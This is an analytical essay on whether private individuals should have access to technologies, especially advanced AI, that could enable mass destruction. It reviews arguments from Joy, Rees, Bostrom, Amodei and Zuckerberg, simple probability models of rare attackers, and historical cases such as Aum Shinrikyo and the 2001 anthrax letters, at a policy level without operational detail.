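# Should individuals have access to technology that could cause mass destruction? The case for withholding it and the case against

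## The claim, its terms and its premises

For about twenty-five years, writers on technology and security have argued that nobody should give private individuals the practical ability to kill on a mass scale. Few people would disagree if that ability came by itself. The decision is harder when it comes as a small part of something useful that people want for many harmless reasons, and advanced AI is now the main example. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "a genius in everyone's pocket" could give malicious but otherwise average people the skill to carry out a biological attack with millions of victims. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* that companies should give everybody superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, because he sees a greater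 danger in a few institutions keeping it to themselves.

### Technology, capability and weapon

Much of this dispute depends on what access to such a system actually gives a person. A mass-destruction capability is the practical ability to kill thousands of people or more in one act, by biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or comparable means. The ability is practical if the person could carry out the killing with the skill, money, materials and time they can obtain, so having read about epidemics does not qualify.

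A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, computing or AI, has many uses across the economy, of which only a small share are harmful. A small actor is an individual or small group acting without the resources of a state. The boundary of this category is unclear. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had far more money and organisation than any lone individual, but was still far from being a government.

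Having a technology, having a capability it contains and having a weapon are different things. A person who pays for an AI model has a technology. He has a mass-destruction capability only if the model, together with what he already knows and can obtain, would enable him to cause mass destruction. He has a weapon once he has made or acquired one. Aum had a weapon, but by Amodei's count it killed 14 people, so the cult lacked the capability, at least on that day. A trained virologist might have much of the capability without having or wanting a weapon.

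Governments and companies can step in at any of these points. Zuckerberg wants governments to concentrate on the physical production and distribution of harmful materials, which is the step between capability and weapon. Anthropic also steps in earlier, by running classifiers, separate programs that detect and block a model's output when it bears on biological weapons. If the classifiers work, customers can still use the model but never get the capability. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a similar arrangement for DNA synthesis, in which a small number of closely monitored firms would make DNA to order and people would not buy synthesis machines of their own. Scientists would still get their DNA, but they could no longer make any sequence they liked without being monitored.

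### Joy and Rees

The worry is older than the AI models that revived it. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, set it out in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He wrote that the weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century had depended on rare raw materials, protected information or large-scale activity, which kept them mostly in the hands of states. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to remove those requirements so that knowledge alone would be enough, a prospect he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

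Joy thought self-replication made the danger worse, because an engineered organism or a tiny machine could make copies of itself, whereas a bomb goes off once. He was also concerned that companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and he saw no clear line between their commercial and military uses. Governments, by contrast, had developed nuclear weapons in national laboratories and could more or less separate the military side of the physics from the commercial side.

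Joy considered defensive shields but rejected them because he thought nobody could build them in time and their side effects might be as dangerous as the threat. He instead proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. According to Joy, American officials had realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but very little effort for a rogue state or terrorist group to copy.

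Joy thought it quite likely that within twenty years engineers would make the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build objects at the atomic scale, but they did not. As examples of lone attackers, Joy used Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs, and a vengeful biologist from a Frank Herbert novel. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. But one murderer and one fictional character don't show how many such people exist.

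Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and then Britain's Astronomer Royal, raised the same fear in his book *Our Final Century* (2003). In an article summarising the book, he wrote that ordinary citizens might come to have the destructive power once held by the few people in charge of the nuclear superpowers. With "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", he argued, one irrational act or one mistake could kill everyone. Arguments about malicious people tend to leave out the possibility of a mistake.

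Rees suspected that such a world would be too unstable ever to come about. He predicted more firmly that, well before then, millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day without an organised network behind them. *Is humanity on the eve of destruction* (Physics Today, 2006) quoted a blunter version from one of his lectures: "In a global village there will be global village idiots." The book became known for giving present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, but that estimate covered every hazard Rees could think of, not only small actors.

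Rees also bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within six months, starting no later than the end of 2020 (Rees, 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*). Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for documenting long declines in violence, took the other side in 2017 for $400. Covid-19 caused well over a million casualties, but the terms excluded natural pandemics. When the bet fell due, the two men agreed that they could not rule out a laboratory leak, so they put off settling it. By June 2021 they thought they might never be able to. The bet is a poor test of the argument about small actors, whatever the origin of Covid-19. A leak would have been an accident at a state institute, and a natural origin would show only that nobody had caused such an event during years when very few people could have.

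Biology has moved most clearly in the direction Joy feared, out of the technologies he discussed. The first human genome took a $3 billion international project. By 2021, Rees and Pinker noted, sequencing one cost less than $1,000, and scientists could build simple genomes from scratch. The expertise was still hard to acquire, and Amodei fears that AI would supply it by tutoring people. Joy had assumed that people would have this knowledge, and he feared intelligent machines chiefly as successors to the human race.

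### The argument, premise by premise

No one writer sets out the whole case in quite this form, but most of it is there in Joy, Rees, Bostrom and Amodei:

1. If very many people hold a mass-destruction capability, someone will use it.
2. A general-purpose technology could put that capability in very many hands.
3. Nobody can deter small actors in the way that states deter one another.
4. Nothing downstream, such as controls on materials, police work or medical defences, would stop them reliably enough.

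Therefore nobody should give individuals the capability.

Premise 1 depends on how many people have access, and it can hold even if almost all of them are decent. Bostrom calls the exceptions the "apocalyptic residual", the few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Amodei fears that if many people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it", though he would bet against an attack coming as soon as it becomes widely possible. The premise is hard to test because "sooner or later" sets no deadline, so a few years without an attack would not refute it. It also covers only deliberate use, so if Rees is right about the danger of error, wide possession is somewhat more dangerous than the premise implies.

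Whether a general-purpose technology could spread the capability is mostly a factual question, and the answer may vary by technology and by year. Giving many people access to an AI model does not necessarily give them the capability. Premise 2 holds only if the version released to the public keeps the dangerous part, and that part works for people who could not have managed without it. Someone could accept all the other premises and still think that no product on sale today meets these conditions.

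The premise about deterrence is a response to the objection that the law already threatens mass murderers with terrible penalties. Bostrom argues that for sufficiently destructive technologies, this threat would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught, because some people would go ahead anyway. That leaves physical prevention and defence. The meaning of "reliably enough" depends on the damage one failure could do. Stopping ninety-nine attackers in a hundred is excellent policing if they have knives, but not if the one who gets through has a contagious agent that could kill a million people.

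The scale of harm a writer has in mind matters for the same reason. Bostrom's paper concerns "civilizational devastation", which he defines as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a comparable economic collapse. The definition of mass-destruction capability above starts at thousands of deaths. An argument that justifies drastic measures to prevent devastation on Bostrom's scale does not necessarily justify them to prevent an attack that kills thousands.

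The four premises are about what would happen, but the conclusion is about what people should do, so the argument also needs a premise that the harm avoided is worse than the harm done by withholding. The harm done by withholding includes what people lose when a useful technology reaches them late, in a weaker form or not at all, and the concentration of power in the hands of whoever withholds it. Zuckerberg emphasizes this last harm, and in the interview behind Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others raise. Amodei also takes it seriously. He thinks people should probably worry substantially more about powerful actors using AI to seize control than about small actors using it to destroy. The two men disagree about whether that fear is a reason to leave dangerous capabilities in public hands.

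### How much the conclusion forbids

"Individuals should not be given the capability" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in what they would cost.

The mildest reading of the claim is that no individual should hold a mass-destruction capability, which leaves open who may have the surrounding technology. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts some version of that. Zuckerberg says that AI companies should keep reducing the biological and chemical risks in their models. He sees less urgency than Amodei does, because there are few precedents from which to judge the danger, and he would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. If a weapon can kill thousands at a time, however, thousands may die before the strategy changes. Rees probably belongs here too. He has described the danger better than he has specified what to forbid, but with Pinker he backed tighter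 security and independent monitoring for laboratories that study lethal pathogens. Even this reading needs exceptions for specialists who already have the skills, and Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some kinds of laboratory.

A stronger version holds that nobody should release a technology to individuals until they have removed the dangerous capability from it. Amodei comes closest to this in practice. When Anthropic's tests showed its models nearing the danger point in mid-2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 and its successors with extra protections. The knowledge is still in the model, but classifiers restrict customers' access to it. Bostrom's plan for DNA synthesis has the same structure. Zuckerberg opposes this as a general policy because he thinks restricting what individuals can do leads towards centralisation, and he has said that Meta will resume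 releasing open-source models. Developers cannot keep such classifiers in place on a model that anyone can download, run and alter.

Few people hold the most sweeping version of the claim, that individuals should never have the technology. Joy comes closest, but he wanted companies and governments to give up the dangerous technologies too. Amodei admires Joy's essay but rejects its remedy. Bostrom thinks a complete halt to technological development would itself amount to an existential catastrophe, although he would have researchers avoid certain especially dangerous lines of work. Zuckerberg argues against the notion that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power", a view closer to the sweeping version than to anything Amodei proposes.

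The choice between the last two depends largely on whether anyone can remove the capability and leave the rest of the technology working. A total ban needlessly gives up the technology's other uses if that is possible. If it isn't, "until they have removed it" means never, and the stronger version becomes the most sweeping one. Joy thought the good and bad uses of the technologies he wrote about were too entangled to separate. Anthropic is betting that it can separate them well enough in AI, and Amodei says its classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models.

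## How a few destructive people matter in a large population

Premise 1 is that someone will use a mass-destruction capability if very many people have it. The best-known argument for this premise begins with Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment.

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, the leading figure in nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Luckily, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

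In this world Szilard cannot keep the secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the idea. Even if he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder what the danger is, and some will guess correctly. Scientists abroad will discover it anyway. The government could try to confiscate glass, metal and batteries, but they are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy many cities, and governments respond with constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can put a bomb together.

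The story shows that people are safe from nuclear-armed individuals partly because of a fact of physics that nobody chose. It doesn't show that any real technology is like the one it describes, which Bostrom regards as an open question. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". On this view, technology is extremely unlikely ever to make ruin nearly inevitable, even in a world as loosely governed as today's.

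Nielsen, a physicist, thinks the absence of accidental explosions so far is weak evidence for the friendly view that easy nukes are impossible. He argues that only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, while people who understand the physics can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire. They would have no reason to suspect that one could consume their world until they had learned enough chemistry to start it. The planet is imaginary and gives no reason to think that Earth has a comparable hidden danger.

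### What counts as a vulnerability

Bostrom says there is a Type-1 vulnerability when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would be extremely likely to devastate civilisation with it if the world remains in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and people have the wide range of motives they have now.

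His threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now means about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The economic equivalent is a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by 15 per cent or less.

Most of the bombers in the easy-nukes story want something smaller than the end of the world, such as revenge on one city or a ransom from it. Bostrom points out that hundreds of them could bring down a civilisation without coordinating. At least for this kind of weapon, the "apocalyptic residual" is therefore broader than its name suggests, and counting only people who want to kill everybody would underestimate it.

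The more damage each use of a technology does, the harder the technology can be to use and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities would probably escape destruction, so this might not be a Type-1 vulnerability, although a rich terrorist group would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of the same size and skill works for a year to make a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. He expects this to end civilisation within a few years, because only one team anywhere has to succeed.

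### The arithmetic of large numbers

Let N be the number of people who have the capability, and p the chance that any one of them carries out a successful attack in a given year. Each person refrains or fails with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, the chance that all of them do so is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small.

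The expected number of attacks is Np in one year and Np times the number of years over a longer period. The table uses a p of one in a million throughout.

| People or states with the capability | Period | Expected attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 year | 0.000009 | about 1 in 110,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 years | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 year | 1 | 63% |
| 8.3 billion | 1 year | 8,300 | practically certain |

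The first row uses nine for N because nine states have nuclear weapons. The row shows only how much a small N reduces the risk. It isn't evidence that nuclear war is unlikely, since few people would put a nuclear state's yearly chance of using its weapons as low as one in a million.

If all 8.3 billion people had the capability, keeping the risk of an attack to 1 per cent a year would require p to be about one in a trillion. No upbringing, law or psychological test could make anybody that reliable, and even if one did, the chance of an attack within a century would be 63 per cent.

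Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attack if they could and can't be deterred, which would mean over 8,300 people worldwide. This share isn't quite the same as p, because some of these people might fail or wait for years. Bostrom also gives no data for his estimate. The case for premise 1 is strong if the true share is anywhere near it, but we can't get the true share from the arithmetic.

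### Sotos's model of a civilisation's lifetime

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses almost the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last. Sotos wanted to explain why astronomers find no sign of other civilisations. If E people, groups or states are able to end civilisation, and each has a yearly chance P of doing so, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). Its median lifetime is then about 0.7/(E × P) years, and its mean lifetime is below 1/(E × P) years.

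Sotos puts E, the number of people able to end civilisation, at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have a median lifetime of a thousand years, P, the chance that each of them ends it in a given year, must be no more than 0.00035. To see how far biotechnology might raise E, he counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million, of which some 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. The count is a rough guide to how many people could use a civilisation-ending technique if somebody discovered one, though he doesn't suggest that they can end civilisation now.

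If 10,000 people had such a technique and P were one in ten million, civilisation would have a 1 per cent chance of ending within about ten years. With a million people, P would have to be one in a billion to keep the risk the same, which Sotos calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". At that level of risk, civilisation's median lifetime would be about 700 years. If E, the number of capable people, grew by 1 per cent a year, a median lifetime of 600 years would shrink to about 190.

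Unlike premise 1, the model includes the mistakes that worried Rees, because P covers incompetence and bad safeguards as well as malice. But Sotos has publication counts to inform his estimate of E and nothing comparable for P. He also assumes that the weapon never fails and that its first use ends civilisation.

The last assumption greatly affects the result. Sotos describes an earlier model, by Cooper in 2013, with ten billion people who each have a one in ten million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. That amounts to a thousand attacks in the first year. Sotos's formula would give such a civilisation a mean lifetime of under nine hours, but Cooper got 8,000 years. Cooper counted the civilisation as ended only when fewer than 4,000 people were left, and each attack presumably also killed many of the future attackers. Surviving for 8,000 years on those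 terms would not be a success, but the gap shows that a "lifetime" means little unless one knows what the modeller counts as the end.

### Where the assumptions matter

Both formulas assume that people act independently, but real attackers copy one another. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack by an individual, the idea would be on everybody's mind and more people would act on it. Imitation raises the number of later attacks but not the chance of a first one. This matters a great deal for easy nukes, where devastation takes hundreds of attacks, but hardly at all for bio-doom, where one is enough. A first attack might also frighten governments into measures that reduce N or p.

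The formulas also give everybody the same fixed probability of attacking, p. Sotos says that his results are the best case for any given average, since letting p vary would shorten the lifetime. He is right about variation between people. Suppose one person in a million is certain to attack and the rest never would. The average p is one in a million, but the chance of an attack among those million people is 100 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking.

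But he is wrong about uncertainty that affects everybody at once. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that the technique works for nobody, and a one in ten chance that it works and p is one in 100,000. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of an attack among a million people is only 10 per cent, and adding a billion more people would not raise it. This kind of doubt is common with untried technologies. Strictly, it belongs to premise 2, because if the technique doesn't work, nobody has the capability.

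The value of p would also change as the capability spread to new kinds of people. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He assumed that about three in ten million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try in a given year, compared with about one in a hundred million people outside the sciences.

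In Righetti's baseline, about 89,000 people could engineer a virus and the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15 per cent. In a scenario where AI guides people through both the laboratory work and the planning, 981,000 people could do it and the chance is about 1 per cent, so the risk grows sevenfold while the number of capable people grows elevenfold. The yearly chance per capable person is roughly one in 60 million in the baseline and one in 90 million with AI, far below the one in a million in the table. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so the central figure is very uncertain. But he estimates that an epidemic of this kind would kill 2.5 million people, which makes a 1 per cent yearly chance a serious risk.

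The symbol p also combines whether someone tries with whether they succeed, and it leaves out how many people die. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, treat attempt rate, success rate and severity as separate factors and multiply them. They think AI help with planning will probably raise the first two, but they are less sure about severity because the attacker still has to carry out the plan in the physical world.

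According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, chemical and biological terrorism has roughly followed a power law in which attacks with ten times the casualties are about a third as common. About one attack in thirty would then have more than a thousand casualties. If the same rule held for larger attacks, about one in a thousand would exceed a million, and one in 35,000 would reach Bostrom's 1.2 billion. A world with one attack every year could therefore go tens of thousands of years without devastation. The paper calls this extrapolation "naive", and it treats casualties, which include the injured, as deaths. The larger problem is that the rule is based on attacks with weapons that mostly could not spread by themselves, while Joy and Bostrom worry about technology that would not follow this pattern.

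### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a "risk chain" model to examine whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the many amateurs or the few powerful actors. An attacker must get through a series of steps between intending harm and releasing an agent. The chance of passing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest to close to one for the strongest. Power follows a power law, so weak attackers vastly outnumber strong ones.

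They found that the likely perpetrator of an event is nevertheless a powerful one, because the chances of success at each step multiply along the chain. Suppose that ten strong organisations each have a 90 per cent chance at each step, a million weak individuals each have a 10 per cent chance, and all of them try. With ten steps, a strong organisation succeeds about 35 per cent of the time and a weak individual once in ten billion attempts. On average, the organisations would have three or four successes and the individuals practically none. With two steps, the organisations would have about eight successes and the individuals 10,000. On these numbers, the individuals overtake the organisations when the chain shrinks from six steps to five.

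Sandberg and Nelson report the same pattern, in which weak actors can quickly become the more likely source of harm as steps disappear. This pattern is a better guide to what a new technology might do than the simple formula. A tool that removes one step out of ten may leave amateurs almost as harmless as before, but a later tool that removes another step may make them much more dangerous. They also found that when the steps are unequal, the hardest one most limits who can succeed. A product that makes every easy step easier but leaves the hardest unchanged would then change very little.

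Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that by far the hardest step is learning how an organism will spread among real populations. He says nobody can calculate this from the organism's design, and that finding out takes a large and expensive research programme. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could cause a global biological catastrophe, and that governments should look for such programmes rather than try to control access for large numbers of people.

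Montague presents his argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says thought that amateurs pose most of the danger. Their abstract contradicts this, and his argument is closer to a strong version of their finding about the hardest step. His estimate that this step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones is a judgement, not a measurement. His argument also covers only new agents with global effects. He sets aside known diseases such as smallpox because doctors would recognise them and already have vaccines, but an outbreak could still kill thousands before the authorities contained it. If he is right, individuals are very unlikely to cause devastation in Bostrom's sense, but his argument leaves open whether they could cause mass destruction, which has a lower threshold.

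Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since made the related complaint that the field is "overly focused" on the lone virus terrorist and neglects states and terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes their article with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

### Can good people outweigh bad ones?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave the argument about rare wickedness a moral basis in 2008. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, trace it to the observations that a minority of people want to cause mass destruction and that such destruction is much easier to cause than any good that could make up for it. One arsonist can burn down in an hour a building that took a team a year to put up. The formula for the probability of at least one attack has the same asymmetry, because 999,999 harmless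 people don't cancel out one attacker.

Persson and Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, implants or genetic changes to make people cleverer, would speed up science and so make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. They saw this as a reason against cognitive enhancement unless it came with moral enhancement of humanity, meaning biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They thought moral enhancement was possible in principle but probably a long way off. They did not claim to have weighed every reason for and against cognitive enhancement.

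John Harris, another philosopher, denies that doing harm is obviously easier than doing good. Carter and Gordon report his counterexamples, the campaigns against smallpox and polio. These did immense good, but they needed governments and health workers worldwide, and Persson and Savulescu worry about what a few people can do without help. Harris's other objection is harder to answer. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, explain that if cleverer researchers would cure diseases sooner, people die every day that the world waits for moral enhancement.

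Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that the proposal defeats itself. If scientists continue researching enhancement, they add to the knowledge that the wicked minority could misuse. If they stop, they will never develop the moral enhancement meant to save everyone. Fenton thought that Persson and Savulescu had exaggerated the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalued its benefits, and that humanity might need it to survive. Her dilemma is a good objection to stopping research but a weaker one to restricting who gets the results, because a government could let some scientists continue without giving everybody what they find.

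Gordon and Ragonese propose giving cognitive enhancement at first only to researchers who work on moral enhancement. Once those researchers had made moral enhancement safe and effective, other people could have cognitive enhancement too, provided they accepted moral enhancement first. Carter and Gordon deny that cognitive and moral enhancement can be separated, because a flourishing mind has wisdom, and wisdom is partly moral. That may be true of flourishing, but a poisoner needs only skill, and many skilled people are not wise.

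Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual through moral enhancement would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing people a future technology would require for devastation, and he treats one, ten, a hundred or a thousand as about equally likely. Reducing the residual from 8,300 people to 4,150 would help only if devastation required more than 4,150 people. On his assumption, this would reduce the risk by about 8 per cent.

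If a capability is so hard to use that the expected number of attacks is well below one a year, however, halving the number of willing people roughly halves the risk. Bostrom accepts a version of this for the early years of a technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it and employers can screen them. A treatment to improve the character of the whole population would do the most good while the danger was still small, and the people who most needed it would be the least likely to volunteer.

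## The objection that people who want mass destruction are rare

Chemists, pharmacists, pest controllers and microbiologists have handled dangerous substances for generations, and hardly any have used them to kill large numbers of strangers. If wide access led to catastrophe, we would expect to have seen more of it by now. Zuckerberg makes this point in Meta's essay of August 2026, writing that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds "for decades but this has rarely become a significant issue", perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks.

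He is probably right that mass destruction is unprofitable. A ransomware gang needs victims who are alive and able to pay, and it couldn't make money from an epidemic. But the writers who worry about small actors are thinking of cults, ideologues and people with a grudge against the world, whom they don't expect to be motivated by profit. A cult that spends millions of dollars to hasten the apocalypse doesn't mind losing the money.

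The objection is stronger without this guess. It requires only that people willing to use a mass-destruction capability, and able to follow through, be so rare that the expected number of attacks stays small even when many people have it. Premise 1 would then be false for any realistic number of holders. The main evidence is what private individuals have done with chemical and biological agents so far.

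### What small actors have done

In September 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune in Oregon, contaminated the salad bars of ten restaurants with salmonella. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts this among the successful uses of a biological agent by rogue actors. The Rajneeshees wanted to make voters too ill to turn out in a county election. They sickened 751 people but killed nobody, and they don't seem to have intended to kill anyone.

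Aum Shinrikyo did want mass death. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse, then taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided that they should bring it about. He seems to have made that decision after the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries. The head of its biological weapons work had done doctoral work in virology.

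Those weapons failed. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) from interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. In 1990 the cult sprayed what it believed was a deadly toxin from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police didn't notice. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax and killed, at most, some birds and pets. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of anthrax or of the bacterium that makes the toxin, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it if it had.

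The cult had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Its sarin killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto in June 1994. The Tokyo subway attack the following March killed 13 and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (later counts, such as Amodei's, give 14 deaths). Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained when he presented the study that a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The study compared groups like Aum to Russian roulette, where most of the chambers are harmless and some are loaded, and its publisher, CNAS (2011), repeated the comparison.

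In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and to Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. Amodei says only that Ivins "seems to have orchestrated" the attacks. According to Bleek, the letters and Aum's programme are the only known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon.

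Wider counts show a similar pattern. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a University of Maryland database of 593 non-state plots and attacks from 1990 to 2024, mostly ideological, that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Of these, 309 never reached an attempt. Only 28 of the other 284 were biological, and since 2011 every biological attack has used a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person. Investigators or reporters confirmed 546 deaths across 65 attacks. That total for thirty-five years is below the threshold for a single act of mass destruction, which is thousands of deaths. Binder thinks the true total is probably higher, because published information doesn't establish how many people died in 28 of the attacks.

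Even these figures exaggerate how many people wanted mass death. The 284 attacks include 22 by opponents of abortion, whose usual chemical tactic in the 1990s was pouring a foul-smelling acid into clinics. At least 122 took place around active insurgencies, where fighters used chemicals as one of several battlefield weapons. The numbers have also been falling since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any kind.

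### Motive and ability

Amodei doesn't dispute that such attacks are rare, but he explains their rarity differently. Killing on this scale takes both motive and ability, and he thinks the two may be negatively correlated. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Somebody who wants to kill strangers at random usually has none of these. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, had recommended biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he could make them. Amodei fears that AI would give "the disturbed loner" the ability of a virologist. The correlation would then break, and the rarity of past attacks would no longer be a reason to expect few in the future.

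This reply works even if motive and ability are unrelated. Suppose, as Bostrom does, that one person in a million would attack if able to. In Righetti's baseline, about 89,000 people could engineer a virus, so the expected number of willing attackers among them is 0.09, and most likely there are none. If a technology extended the ability to 1 per cent of the world's population, the expected number would be 83. We should therefore expect almost no attacks on record while few people are able, even if those few are as willing to attack as everyone else. If they are less willing, the number of willing attackers would rise more steeply as the ability spread.

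It isn't clear that there is one. Binder also describes a database of 541 individual attackers and plotters. Education is known for only 148 of them, but 54 of those had done some postgraduate study and another 51 had been undergraduates, which makes the 148 better educated than the public in most countries. News reports may be more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one, however. Righetti assumed that biologists with doctorates are thirty times as likely as people outside the sciences to try to start an epidemic. He and Amodei could both be right, because Righetti is estimating who would think of using a virus and Amodei is describing who wants to kill. An AI model that suggested using a virus and explained how to do it would make attackers less dependent on having the idea or the expertise themselves.

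However, a degree doesn't necessarily make someone skilled with pathogens, and the data on skill support Amodei. Binder concludes that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological experience, and that sophisticated biological work is extremely uncommon and confined to criminal cases involving insiders. Twelve individuals in the database each killed five or more people, 203 in total, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. All twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives, a category that covers greed and grudges against employers and rivals. So an unskilled person with a private motive can poison a dozen or more people, but nobody in the database, skilled or not, has killed thousands.

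Amodei says the best objection to his own view, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that disturbed people may not take up a method just because it becomes available. A biological attack might infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and it offers nothing to people with military fantasies. Even with an AI model as a guide, it might take months of patient work. He thinks all this may turn out to be true but still calls it "very flimsy protection", because motives change and because committed terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers will put in the time. Aum, for example, went on for years after its first attack had no effect.

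### Few who want to, or few who can

Kempkey and colleagues separate the attempt rate from the success rate, which suggests a way to test the two explanations. If hardly anybody wants mass destruction, there should be few attempts of any kind, and skilled people should be as inactive as everyone else. If people want it but can't manage it, there should be many bungled or abandoned plots, and frustrated plotters should later turn to guns and bombs.

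Binder found that 12 of 32 voluntarily abandoned plots led to a conventional plot afterwards. An Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan in 2017, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then went back to chemicals before the police stopped it. These people still wanted to kill. Nobody knows whether they switched because the chemicals were too difficult or because a bomb looked like the better weapon, and Binder asks for more research on that choice.

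Sceptics have long thought that bombs usually suit terrorists better than chemical or biological weapons. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1975 that terrorists want many people watching more than they want many people dead, although he later conceded that some want both. Ouvry, which sells protective equipment and has no obvious reason to play down the danger, counted chemical weapons in 344 of 201,183 terrorist incidents over 49 years and biological weapons in 36. Explosives featured in nearly half and firearms in about a third. According to Bleek, Asahara eventually decided that the Americans had deliberately exaggerated bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked.

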